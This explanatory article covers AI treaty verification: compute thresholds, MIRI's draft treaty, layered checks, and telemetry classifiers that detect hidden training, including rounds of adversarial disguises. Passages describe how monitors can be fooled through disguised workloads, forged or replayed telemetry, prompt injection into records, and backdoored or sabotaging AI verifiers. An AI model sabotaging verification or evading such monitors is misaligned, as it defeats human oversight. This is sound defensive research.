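# Using AI systems to verify compliance with international AI agreements

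## What verification by AI means

Verification is the part of an international agreement that lets each party check whether the others are keeping it. Arms control treaties have relied on satellites, inspectors and tamper-proof seals for this. Researchers are now working out how to verify agreements that would limit artificial intelligence, such as caps on the size of the models that states may train. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such proposals. The term "AI verification" usually refers to checking AI systems and how they are developed. According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board uses it to mean independent confirmation of how developers train a system, what it can do and whether they tested its safety properly. Some researchers also propose using AI to do part of the checking.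 An AI verifier, in that sense, is any AI system, from a small classifier to a language model, that analyzes evidence for the party doing the checking.

### Why a state would want proof

A state that limits its own AI development while a rival continues will fall behind and weaken its own industry, and it may get very little safety in return. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that, if carelessly developed, would make it easier for terrorists to obtain weapons of mass destruction. A state that develops its own systems carefully still faces this danger from everyone else's.

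Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players would both do better by cooperating but each has a reason to cheat. When the same players meet repeatedly, cooperation can hold if each can detect cheating and respond to it. Without that ability to detect cheating, a deal that everyone prefers may be out of reach. States did not agree to the Chemical Weapons Convention until negotiators had worked out how to verify it, which took decades. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. Harack and colleagues expect states to be more demanding about AI, given how much strategic value it may have.

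The literature borrows the terms "prover" and "verifier" from computer security. The prover is the state or company under scrutiny, which claims to comply, and the verifier is the state or body that checks the claim. In a treaty between two rivals, each would be both prover and verifier. The design has to work even if the prover is lying. Usually the prover begins by declaring its data centers and what it ran in them. The verifier then has to establish that the declaration is true, that the declared activity is allowed, and that nothing is missing. Ruling out omissions is the hardest of these, because a state can show what it has much more easily than what it lacks. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) focuses on one such negative claim, in which the operator of a computing cluster, as prover, must show that no undeclared workloads ran on it.

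### Why the checking starts with chips

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, together with the code that uses them. Training produces or changes a model by running it on enormous amounts of data and repeatedly adjusting its weights. Fine-tuning is further training that changes a finished model's behavior. Inference is running a finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program.

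The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP is a total and is easily confused with FLOP per second, which is a speed. An Nvidia H100, the chip researchers use as a yardstick, performs at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Ten thousand of them running at 40% of that speed for 100 days would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Treaty drafts often set their limits as totals of this kind. AI chips are processors designed for such arithmetic at scale, and a data center is the building that houses them with their power supply and cooling. Ten thousand H100s need about 10 megawatts, by Koopmanschap and Barten's figures.

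The technical inputs to an AI model are data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to see. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) explains why compute is easier to govern. Large clusters are detectable because they need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. Governments can block access to chips much more easily than access to ideas. Chips and the operations they perform can be counted. Very few firms make advanced chips or the equipment needed to produce them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, and Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips.

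Counting chips also helps with the omissions. If inspectors know roughly how many chips a state owns, they can estimate its total chip-hours and subtract those the state can account for. The remainder limits how large a hidden project could be, as long as the state has no secret chips.

Algorithmic research can be hard to detect because some of it needs few chips. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study by Peter Barnett of the algorithmic innovations behind the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of them took less computing capacity to develop than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. The problem is partly offset because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to push the frontier eventually need more chips and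 become easier to notice.

Knowing where the chips are doesn't settle the main question, which is what they are being used for. Most chips that run AI models can also train them, so a verifier has to deal with a prover who insists, in the words of MIRI's *Summary*, "I'm only using these chips for inference." (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a Californian group that favors a halt to frontier AI development.) A satellite image shows the rough scale of a data center but not which computations run inside, so a person or an AI system has to look more closely.

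### Secrets on both sides

Provers will resist disclosing the information that would demonstrate compliance, because a rival might also use it to learn what to copy or where to strike. Harack and colleagues call this problem the transparency-security tradeoff. It has undermined inspections before. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors because he feared that what they learned about the regime's security apparatus would help foreign powers attack it. Worries about the trade secrets of civilian biotechnology firms are one of the main reasons the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification.

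In AI, the secrets are unusually concentrated. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model for most purposes, and the training code may be nearly as valuable. The same machines may hold customers' private data, and some may be doing work for an army or intelligence agency, which makes even their location sensitive. The verifier also has secrets to protect. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, points out that a test of whether a model understands biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge, and that a prover who sees any test in advance can train the model to pass it.

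The severity of the conflict depends a good deal on how much the verifier learns beyond what it needs. A method that revealed only whether a party complied might avoid the conflict altogether. Nuclear experts have pursued this with information barriers, devices that measure something secret and show the inspector only a pass or a fail.

Human inspectors are good at checking hardware, because they can walk through a data center and see its layout, chips and cabling. They are less suited to reading code, data or logs, because nobody can erase their memory afterwards. Harack and colleagues consider having human assessors examine such material in a neutral data center that both sides guard, and send out a single yes-or-no bit for each judgment. The assessors might then have to accept a ban of some years on working for any state or major AI company. In the extreme case they would live in isolated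 quarters for years, which Harack and colleagues think unworkable in most situations. Scale is another problem, since the world has millions of AI chips and a training data set can run to petabytes. It is doubtful that a person could add much to what their software tools already report.

A computer program can, in principle, do the same reading under tighter limits. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) describes an arrangement in which two parties who distrust each other agree on a model, the exact question it will answer, and the only replies it may give, such as YES and NO. The model reads the private material, replies, and keeps no memory of what it read.

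A yes-or-no reply carries at most one bit of information, but a thousand replies can carry a thousand bits, and 256 are enough to spell out a typical encryption key. The parties would therefore have to agree on the number and wording of the questions as well as the form of the answers. Information can also leak through how long the machine takes or how much power it draws, a risk that Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge. The arrangement works only if both sides can confirm that the agreed model is the one running and that it really does forget. For this, most proposals rely on a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that shields data from the machine's owner and can prove which code it runs.

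### Three jobs an AI verifier could do

*Sorting physical signals.* Here the AI verifier estimates whether chips are training a model or running one, without seeing any code or data. It uses telemetry, the readings that a chip or data center gives about itself, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, perhaps along with measurements of network traffic. The two activities differ physically. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, calculated the network traffic for Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion weights. In ordinary training, each group of 128 chips sends out a correction for every weight and receives the combined corrections back, about 810 gigabytes each way every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes per second. When the same group runs the finished model, only text moves in and out, at about 85 kilobytes per second, which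 is roughly 1.5 million times less.

A state that wanted to cheat would try to close this gap. By Scher and Thiergart's rough estimate, published methods for training across distant sites might let the chips exchange a hundredth of the data a hundredth as often. The gap would then shrink to about 150 to one. They expect that it will be difficult to classify workloads from outside measurements, such as power use, if a state is determined to fool the classifier. They expect it to be more feasible if the prover grants temporary access to its code, because the classifier can then learn from correctly labeled examples.

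Searching open and intelligence data needs no cooperation from the prover. The AI verifier searches satellite images, building permits, company documents, sales records and intelligence collected by a state for signs of undeclared data centers. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably find facilities above about 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones, which are harder to tell from ordinary buildings. The secrets at risk are mostly those of the verifying state, because disclosing a finding may expose its intelligence methods.

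*Judging the content of secret records.* An inspector agent is an AI verifier, built on a language model, that reads the prover's code, experiment logs or training records and returns a verdict. Scher describes an automated code review that would report only a finding, such as that a program contains a novel and therefore forbidden training algorithm, without revealing the program itself. This works only if the reviewing model is competent, resistant to manipulation and not inclined to sabotage the verification, and if outside inspectors can confirm that the review takes place every time it should. Scher and Thiergart estimated in late 2024 that AI systems able to work on sensitive data and release only a harmless result were one to four years away.

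Doing one of these jobs well does not make up for doing another badly. Records at the declared sites can show no violations while the forbidden training run takes place somewhere else, and a prover trying to avoid detection will cheat wherever the checking is weakest. Baker and colleagues conclude that a verification system is about as likely to catch a violation as its weakest part.

### Four questions about any AI verifier

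Whether an AI verification system belongs in a treaty depends on whether it detects violations, whether it leaks secrets, whether someone can deceive or tamper with it, and who acts on its findings.

Two numbers describe how well a system detects violations. The detection rate is the share of violations it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of compliant activity it wrongly flags. Suppose a verifier checks 1,000 data centers, 10 of which are secretly training a forbidden model, with a system that has a 90% detection rate and a 10% false-positive rate. The system flags 9 of the 10 violators, but it also flags 99 of the 990 compliant sites, so only one alarm in twelve is real. With a false-positive rate of 1%, there would be about 10 false alarms, and roughly half of all alarms would be real. When violations are rare, a system that sounds accurate can still produce mostly false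 alarms, and each one either leads to an intrusive visit to a rival's data center or makes people more likely to ignore later alarms.

Both the prover and the verifier have secrets that could leak, and the verifier's include its hidden tests. A prover can deceive the system from outside, for example by disguising a training run so that its power use resembles inference. It can also use prompt injection, planting text in the records to change how a language model processes them. Rigging happens earlier, when whoever builds the system gives it a backdoor, a hidden behavior triggered by a chosen signal. A prover could use a backdoor to make the system overlook its violations, while a verifier could use one to extract secrets or fabricate an accusation.

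Verification is separate from enforcement. In nuclear non-proliferation, as Baker and colleagues note, the International Atomic Energy Agency checks compliance and refers apparent violations to states for enforcement, mainly through the UN Security Council. An AI verifier that may report only "violation" is hard to fit into this process, because withholding details protects the prover but leaves governments with less evidence to show anyone who doubts the charge. Harack and colleagues would keep human assessors available for such disputes. If an automated check raised an alarm, or the verifier challenged its result, the assessors would enter the guarded data center and examine the records themselves.

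## What a treaty limiting AI training would ask inspectors to find

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI published the text of a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would halt progress toward artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks, which they argue could lead to human extinction if built too early. They concede that governments don't yet have the political will for the treaty. They also describe many of its numbers as guesses, but the numbers are specific enough to work out what an inspector would have to find.

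### The limits in the draft

States that joined would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a low limit. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times as much, and developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit by mid-2025. Many of those models have public weights that nobody can recall, so the draft sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, which is further training of a finished model.

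Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would be legal under supervision. The developer would submit its code, its data and an estimate of the total FLOP in advance. Inspectors from both the United States and China would check on site that the code used only techniques on an approved list, and would have to approve the run in writing. (The commentary on this article describes reporting without approval, so the approval requirement may not be settled.) Anyone could train below 10²² FLOP without permission.

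Owners would also have to register any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips and keep it in a facility open to monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect almost no hobbyists. States would have 120 days to submit a register of their clusters, although an appendix gives a slower timetable. On that timetable, inspectors would start monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, and would take two years to reach the rest.

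The draft also restricts research, because a better algorithm can produce the same model with less computing. The restricted topics include training methods that sharply reduce the FLOP required, methods for training across scattered sites, approaches to AI other than machine learning, and the design of better AI chips. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 research staff, few enough that states might be able to track many of them. They admit that a project to develop a new kind of AI might involve only a handful of people with ordinary hardware.

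Running existing models would stay legal, and the authors are least sure about this part of their scheme. They think it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than that nobody is using an old one for dangerous work, such as research toward superintelligence. In August 2025 they judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much. Models have since become far better at research, and the authors had warned that the longer states waited, the harder monitoring would get, and that it might become impossible.

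### From FLOP to chips to kilowatts

Inspectors can count chips and read electricity meters, but they can't observe FLOP directly. At 40% of its peak speed, an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, or about 3.5 × 10²¹ in 100 days. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the draft's ceiling, would therefore need about 29,000 H100s for 100 days. Each H100 draws 700 watts, and doubling that to 1.4 kilowatts (kW) allows for the rest of the server, the network and the cooling. The cluster would need about 40 megawatts (MW), four times the size at which a data center can be reliably found in satellite images.

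The draft's own limits give much smaller numbers.

| Size of run (FLOP) | H100s needed to finish in 100 days | Power | Time on 16 H100s (22 kW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 40 MW | 500 years |
| 10²⁴ (ban on training) | 290 | 0.4 MW | 5 years |
| 10²³ (ban on post-training) | 29 | 40 kW | 6 months |
| 10²² (supervision begins) | 3 | 4 kW | 18 days |

Scher and colleagues assume faster training, with less precise arithmetic and chips running at half of peak speed. An H100 then delivers about 10¹⁵ useful FLOP per second, so every chip count and running time in the table shrinks by a factor of 2.5. Sixteen chips would need two years to reach the training ban, which Scher and colleagues consider too slow to be practical. They would need only about 73 days to reach the post-training ban, so someone could break that limit on hardware that the treaty doesn't require anyone to register.

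Lowering the registration threshold would narrow this gap, and the paper suggests 8 chips as a possible revision, but small clusters are hard to find. According to the paper, states should be able to locate data centers with 10,000 chips fairly easily, it is uncertain whether they could find ones with 1,000, and the search may become quite difficult below 100. The paper also estimates that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. At the slower speed in the table, 290 H100s would be enough for a forbidden run.

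If intelligence pointed to a hidden site, the draft treaty provides for a challenge inspection, with access within 24 hours. But the treaty's Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would have to approve the inspection by consensus, so as written, either country could block an inspection of itself.

### Six layers of checking

Baker and colleagues sort the more robust verification methods into six layers. Each layer, if fully built, could check an agreement on its own, and states could combine several in case one fails. They had in mind large projects that use thousands of chips for multiple months. Two thousand H100s running for two months perform about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the ceiling in MIRI's draft, so a system that can detect projects of that size could still miss smaller runs that the draft forbids.

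The layers differ in how much they need AI:

- On-chip security features make the chip keep a record of its own work. Secure boot, for instance, lets a chip start only with approved system software, which can then sign a certificate of the code and data that produced a model. Cryptography is enough to check the signature. AI would be helpful afterwards, in deciding whether the certified code breaks a rule.
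- Network taps are devices, vetted by both sides, that record a sample of the data passing between chips for comparison with the declared work. AI is helpful here too. Conventional software could make the comparison if provers declared their work in a fixed format, but it would struggle with programs that its authors hadn't anticipated.
- Analog sensors, such as power meters, show how hard the chips are working. The verifier re-runs random pieces of the declared work on trusted chips, then asks whether all the declared work together explains the readings. Some statistical model is necessary to turn power into an estimate of operations, though engineers could build much of it by hand. Merely sorting workloads into training and inference is a cruder use of such readings, and Baker and colleagues count it only as a supplement.
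- Whistleblower programs protect and perhaps pay employees who report violations. AI is irrelevant to whether someone comes forward, but it may leave fewer people who could. The papers on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini list 287, 529 and 1,254 contributors, and automation could reduce those numbers.
- Interviews with staff depend on how well people lie. AI is irrelevant here unless someone develops a much better lie detector, which Baker and colleagues decline to recommend because governments could abuse it.
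- National intelligence covers human sources, intercepted communications and hacking. AI is helpful for sifting the material, as it is for satellite images, another of the supplements.

Very little of this strictly requires a language model. Baker and colleagues cautiously assumed that neither human nor AI auditors would be available, so they worked out their technical designs for hard-coded tests, which specify every step of the analysis in advance. They acknowledge that such tests could be hard to write because they require so much foresight.

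### What could start now

The Oxford Martin report by Harack and colleagues separates agreements that states could verify today from those that need new equipment. States could already verify agreements to pool resources for a shared goal and, within political limits, agreements to share knowledge of AI risks. They couldn't yet verify rules about what data centers compute, such as a cap on training. Harack and colleagues expect that to become possible with five years of serious effort, perhaps sooner, but even then they expect only limited verification of AI-enabled weapons.

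Some methods need no new technology. Inspectors can count chips and install cameras, and whistleblower programs and interviews could begin quickly. Some leading AI chips already offer confidential computing, the commercial form of the trusted execution environment, and Harack and colleagues think it could be rolled out quickly. Baker and colleagues are more doubtful that it would withstand attacks by a state. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's versions of this and related security technology.

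Harack and colleagues say new devices placed beside the chips might take as little as several months of focused work. Scher and Thiergart estimate that one type, a tamper-proof processor that monitors an AI chip, would take under two years to design and test before anyone could fit it to existing hardware. Features inside the chip take longer. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, estimates two to five years of development, a figure MIRI adopts, and manufacturers would then still have to produce the new chips or modify old ones. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion. Until such technology matured, MIRI's draft would probably require either continuous on-site monitoring or switching the chips off.

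To restrict what chips do without reading any code, Scher and Thiergart propose limiting the bandwidth of the connections that leave each group of, say, 128 chips, so that the connections can carry text but not the traffic needed for training across groups. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, plus physical access to the site.

This would work better against a run of 10²⁶ FLOP than one of 10²⁴. A group of 128 H100s could complete the smaller run on its own in about 226 days, or 90 days at the speed the MIRI paper assumes. To enforce the paper's ceiling, inspectors would have to make the groups much smaller or find out what each group was doing.

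### Why size limits wear out

A limit on FLOP works as long as dangerous models take a lot of FLOP to train and the chips have to be in one place, but neither condition is certain to last.

Distributed training spreads one run across several sites. Nineteen clusters of 16 H100s, each drawing 22 kW, could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days if the connections between them didn't slow the training. This would be illegal under the draft, which treats chips that work together over a network as a single cluster, but from outside each site would look like a room that uses a lot of electricity. Harack and colleagues assume, pessimistically, that such training will work with little loss of efficiency. They point out that Google has already trained a Gemini model across several data centers. That is very different from linking nineteen small rooms, but it is enough to make exempting small sites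 risky.

Scher and Thiergart's answer is to track chips from the factory onward instead of relying on finding the buildings. Tracking should work better for new chips than for those already smuggled. Baker and colleagues add that a highly scattered project would probably need many accomplices, any of whom might talk. Both answers seem stronger against a project with thousands of chips than against one with 300.

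Algorithmic progress reduces the number of chips needed to train a model of a given capability. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024), which the MIRI paper cites, estimates that the FLOP needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years the reduction is 27-fold, so a model that once needed 290 chips for 100 days would need only 11, which nobody would have to register. Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues credit the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with a 7.2-fold reduction in the FLOP needed, equal to nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

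The MIRI plan would ban the research that produces such savings. It would also set the ceiling below the level MIRI considers dangerous, to leave some room for error, and let the head of the treaty's technical body make immediate changes to the thresholds that last 30 days. Baker and colleagues don't expect any fixed limit to hold indefinitely. They would use verification to monitor the most advanced models, so that governments could prepare defenses before the same abilities spread. The MIRI plan is more ambitious, but its limit on chips depends on the ban on research, which is probably harder to verify.

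Growth in inference poses a different problem. Since OpenAI's o-series, which began in 2024, developers have improved results by letting a model reason for longer before it answers. This takes more computing but leaves the weights unchanged, so none of it counts toward the draft's training limits. A legally trained model could therefore become more capable just by running on more chips. Newer training methods further blur the distinction between training and inference. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a problem, which is inference, and the developer then adjusts its weights according to which attempts succeeded.

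The draft would have officials keep testing permitted models, partly to catch cases where new ways of prompting made an old model much more capable. Its authors accept that this may not be enough. They think the agreement would probably work if states adopted it soon, but that its technical basis could weaken if they waited.

### From counting chips to judging their use

The chips that are easiest to count are also the ones whose use matters most. A registered data center with 100,000 H100s would be legal under the draft, and inspectors would know where it was. At the speed MIRI assumes, it could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in less than three hours, or about one part in 3,000 of its yearly capacity. Baker and colleagues warn that methods that observe chips from outside have significant margins of error and suit agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared use. Under MIRI's ceiling, undeclared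 use of even a fraction of one percent of this data center's yearly capacity would be too much.

Inspectors would therefore need to know what the chips were doing almost hour by hour. Sensors might help them tell training from inference, but would reveal much less about whether a program used only approved techniques, whether a supposedly medical model was really a general one, or whether a permitted model was being used for forbidden research. To check those things, a person or an AI system would have to read the code and the records.

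The draft gives the training code to human inspectors, and its list of ways to monitor chips includes cameras, sensors, on-chip mechanisms and re-running declared work, but no AI verifier. The technical body would have to pass everything it received, unfiltered, to both the United States and China. A company in either country that submitted its training code for approval would have to assume that the other country's government might see it.

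Baker and colleagues compare hard-coded tests, human auditors and AI auditors for this work. Hard-coded tests can run without exposing the material to anyone, but the people who write them have to foresee how a prover might cheat. Human auditors can design new tests as they work, but they remember what they read. AI auditors could also adapt their tests, and the parties can erase their memory. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues found it unclear when AI agents would be capable and reliable enough to do this, and expected that running them securely would also be difficult.

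## A classifier that detects training from chip telemetry

Before anyone reads a prover's code, a much simpler program can check whether the chips appear to be training a model. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) built such a program in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, then tried to fool it over five rounds. They presented the work at a workshop of ICML, a major machine-learning conference. Rahman works at MIRI, whose draft treaty depends on distinguishing training from inference.

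### What the chip reports

Nvidia's graphics processors, or GPUs, come with management software that reports on their condition. Rahman and Tajdari take nine readings from it once a second: how busy the processor is, how busy its memory is, how much memory is in use, the power draw, the temperature, the clock speeds of the processor and the memory, and the rates at which data enters and leaves over the link to the host computer. Every Nvidia GPU since the Pascal generation of 2016 provides these readings, and collecting them doesn't slow the chip down. The readings contain no code, weights or text.

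*Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) takes more detailed readings, using counters that record what happens inside each small program the chip runs. According to Rahman and Tajdari, this adds between 1,200 and 5,300% to the running time, so a one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours. *Wave* also checks a model's size instead of detecting training. The accompanying code on GitHub (sept-usc's *Wave*) tests whether a running model is at least as large as its operator claims, or no larger. Inspectors might use that for occasional spot checks of a declared inference service, but operators seem unlikely to accept it running continuously.

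Training can be told apart from inference because it has more steps. Inference consists of a forward pass, in which data flows through the model's weights to produce an output. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and an update that changes the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a given amount of text takes about three times as much as running the model on it. This extra computation uses energy, and Rahman and Tajdari argue that a cheater can shift that energy use in time or reduce it by training less, but can't eliminate it.

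This is a good reason to think hiding training is expensive, but it explains less well how anyone would spot it, because the factor of three applies to each word processed, and telemetry doesn't show how many words a chip has processed. A chip that runs a finished model on three times as much text does the same amount of work without training anything. Rahman and Tajdari found a similar overlap when they ran 286 non-training configurations on an H100. In 101 of them, the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic fell within the range typical of training. They concluded that a classifier has to look at how the readings change over time.

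### How 400 trees vote

The program cuts the telemetry into short windows, usually 30 seconds long, and calculates 166 numbers, or features, for each one. Of these, 117 are ordinary statistics such as the average, maximum and spread, with 13 for each of the nine readings. Another 15 measure repetition by comparing processor use, power and memory use with their values 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 seconds earlier. The remaining features include how steadily memory use climbs and whether power rises and falls in a regular cycle.

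A random forest, which is a collection of decision trees, then classifies the window. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no tests on the features, such as whether average power exceeds a certain level. The computer builds each tree from labeled examples, choosing at every step the test that best separates the categories. Each tree uses a different random sample of the examples, and each test can use only a few randomly chosen features, so the trees tend to make different mistakes. Rahman and Tajdari use 400 trees and combine their votes into a probability. If 300 trees classified the window as training, the estimated probability of training would be about 75%. Whoever runs the classifier decides how high the probability must be to trigger an alarm.

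In the version intended for real use, one forest separates AI from other work, such as video rendering or cryptocurrency mining, and a second separates training from inference. The second forest uses only patterns and ratios, not the absolute levels of power and memory use, partly because these levels differ from chip to chip. Combinations of features seem to matter a good deal, since logistic regression, a simpler method that only adds up weighted features, reached 89.8% accuracy in a test where the random forest reached 98.2%.

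### Five rounds of attack and defense

The experiments consisted of 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, and took about 117 GPU-hours. Of the runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work. In 421 of the training runs, Rahman and Tajdari disguised what the chip was doing.

The forest correctly classified 98.2% of the 30-second windows from runs it hadn't learned from. It flagged 98.9% of the windows recorded during training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. Shortening the windows to 5 seconds made almost no difference. These figures cover both disguised and undisguised runs, but the forest had learned from other runs that used the same disguises.

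New disguises are a harder test. In each round, the researchers devised disguises that the current classifier handled badly and then retrained it. The table gives the share of disguised training that the forest detected before retraining, after retraining on examples of the same disguise, and after retraining on examples of other disguises only.

| Round | Before retraining | Retrained on the same disguise | Retrained on other disguises only |
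|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–96% | 100% | 59–100% |
| 2 | 20–95% | 100% | 80–100% |
| 3 | 48–57% | 100% | 87–100% |
| 4, single chip | 83–100% | 100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several chips | 71–100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 6–100% | 100% | 43–87% |

The last column is the most relevant to a treaty, since a cheating state could invent a disguise nobody had catalogued. Across the 18 kinds of disguise in the first four rounds, the forest's detection rate averaged 95.2% when the disguise was new to it. That average is somewhat too high as an estimate for a treaty, because a cheating state wouldn't pick its disguise at random. Against the most effective of the 18, the rate was 59%.

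In the fifth round, the attackers could study the classifier itself, and detection of unseen disguises averaged 87% for one kind and 43% for the other. Rahman and Tajdari call this a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier. Between rival states, though, it might be normal. A government is unlikely to accept accusations based on a program it can't examine, so the prover would probably have its own copy, and the 43% may predict the system's performance better than the 98%. Retraining restored detection to 100% for every disguise the researchers knew about, so the two sides could keep updating the classifier, but presumably both would have to receive each update.

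The forest did much better when several chips trained together, detecting at least 99.6% of that training even when the disguise was new. Rahman and Tajdari think this is because the chips have to exchange data in ways that are hard to hide. This is encouraging because most forbidden training would use many chips, but their largest test used eight GPUs in one machine. They haven't tested clusters of several machines, or attackers who rewrite the low-level programs that run on the chip.

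The classifier doesn't always work on types of chip it wasn't trained on. A forest trained on one type of data-center chip was more than 90% accurate on other data-center chips, but one trained on a consumer chip often scored below 50% on them. A forest trained on eight types and tested on the ninth was more than 99% accurate, though only on undisguised work. Rahman and Tajdari therefore see little reason for concern, since a regulator can collect examples from many types of chip. But Nvidia made all nine types. A treaty that included China would also have to cover Huawei's chips, and nobody knows yet whether a forest trained on Nvidia's chips would work on them.

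### Whether the readings are genuine

All of these results assume that the classifier receives the chip's actual measurements. That is reasonable when a cloud company monitors its customers, because the company controls the machines. But under a treaty, the prover owns the machines, and the readings pass through the prover's software before reaching the verifier.

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) points out that this software could report readings that nobody measured, or replay old ones from a permitted job. Improving the classifier would not help, because the data would look normal but describe work the chip wasn't doing. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) adds that even the H100 has no sealed log, and that a host computer with enough privileges can reset, forge or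 suppress the chip's counters.

Rahman and Tajdari accept this and list three things the hardware would have to guarantee. The monitoring program must read the counters from a source that the prover can't alter. The readings must travel to the verifier with a signature from a key built into the chip, and with some protection against replaying old data. And the chip must refuse to start an altered version of the monitoring program, such as one that labels everything as inference. As of November 2026, tamper-resistant ways of reading a chip did not exist, according to Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*

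Checking the chip's readings against a second instrument is a partial remedy. Rahman and Tajdari did this on a small scale by plugging a desktop computer into a smart plug that logged its power use. In ordinary runs, the plug's readings and the GPU's own power readings rose and fell together almost watt for watt. In some of the disguised runs, the rest of the computer drew 180 to 230 watts, compared with 68 to 80 for ordinary AI and scientific work, and the GPU's readings did not show this increase. Rahman has since proposed a larger version on Manifund, a site where researchers apply for funding. Rahman acknowledges in the proposal that weaknesses in Nvidia's software, and in any operating system running beside the workload, could let an evader insert false readings. The larger version would surround six older GPUs with a thermal camera, microphones, magnetic sensors and a coil that measures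 current.

Monfared and colleagues take a different approach, for cases where neither the GPU nor its host computer can be trusted. The verifier sends the chip a puzzle whose answer is easy to check, then times the reply. An idle chip answers within a predictable time, so a late answer suggests that the chip is busy with other work, but not that the work is training. Some puzzles exercise the circuits that multiply matrices, which do most of the arithmetic in a language model, and others test whether data is really in the chip's own memory. Monfared and colleagues present these measurements as rough indicators, not proof. The puzzles also use some of the chip's time and power.

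### Measuring from outside the chip

Inspectors can avoid relying on the prover's software by using their own sensor. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a coil around the power cables of a single H200 and recorded the current ten million times a second, for five seconds at a time. They tested 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A random forest classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models it hadn't been trained on. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power use during the weight update, when the chip mostly moves data.

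Disguising training also lowered detection here. Gargiulo and Kulp tested the forest on four disguises, each time leaving the tested disguise out of its training data but including the others. It still detected at least 99% of training under three of them. Under the fourth, it detected 48–88%, until they added a rule to detect the update specifically, which raised the figure to at least 98%. All four disguises slowed training by 28–69%.

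To use the probe, inspectors need physical access to the machine and would probably have to monitor it continuously. A fast sensor may also reveal more than they are entitled to know, since attackers have used similar emissions to recover a model's design and even its weights. The two sides might be able to limit this risk by agreeing on a sensor that is too slow to capture the most sensitive details, since Gargiulo and Kulp's forest did almost as well after they thinned out the recordings 256-fold.

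Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of chip and sensor but looked for departures from a declared workload instead of for training itself. The prover declares what a chip will do, such as answer users' questions or sit idle, and inspectors record the current while it does so. The program learns only from those recordings and flags anything that doesn't resemble them. Because it doesn't rely on examples of cheating, a new disguise has less of an advantage.

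In Kimpson's tests, the program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, under each of the five disguises. It also detected all 188 bursts of training hidden within declared work, typically after three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but half an hour of that time, so the real rate of false alarms during inference could be as high as six an hour. Kimpson also used only one chip and one very small model, whereas a commercial operator might have to declare and record hundreds of different jobs.

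A second paper from ICML 2026, *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, describes a program that learned only from the power readings of a GPU training Meta's Llama models. It classified the training of Alibaba's Qwen models as similar and inference as different. It also classified the training of ResNet-50, an image-recognition model, as different, while BERT, an older language model, was closer to the boundary. Such a verifier might therefore miss a forbidden run that used an unfamiliar design. Kimpson's program should flag that run, but it would also flag every harmless job that the prover forgot to declare.

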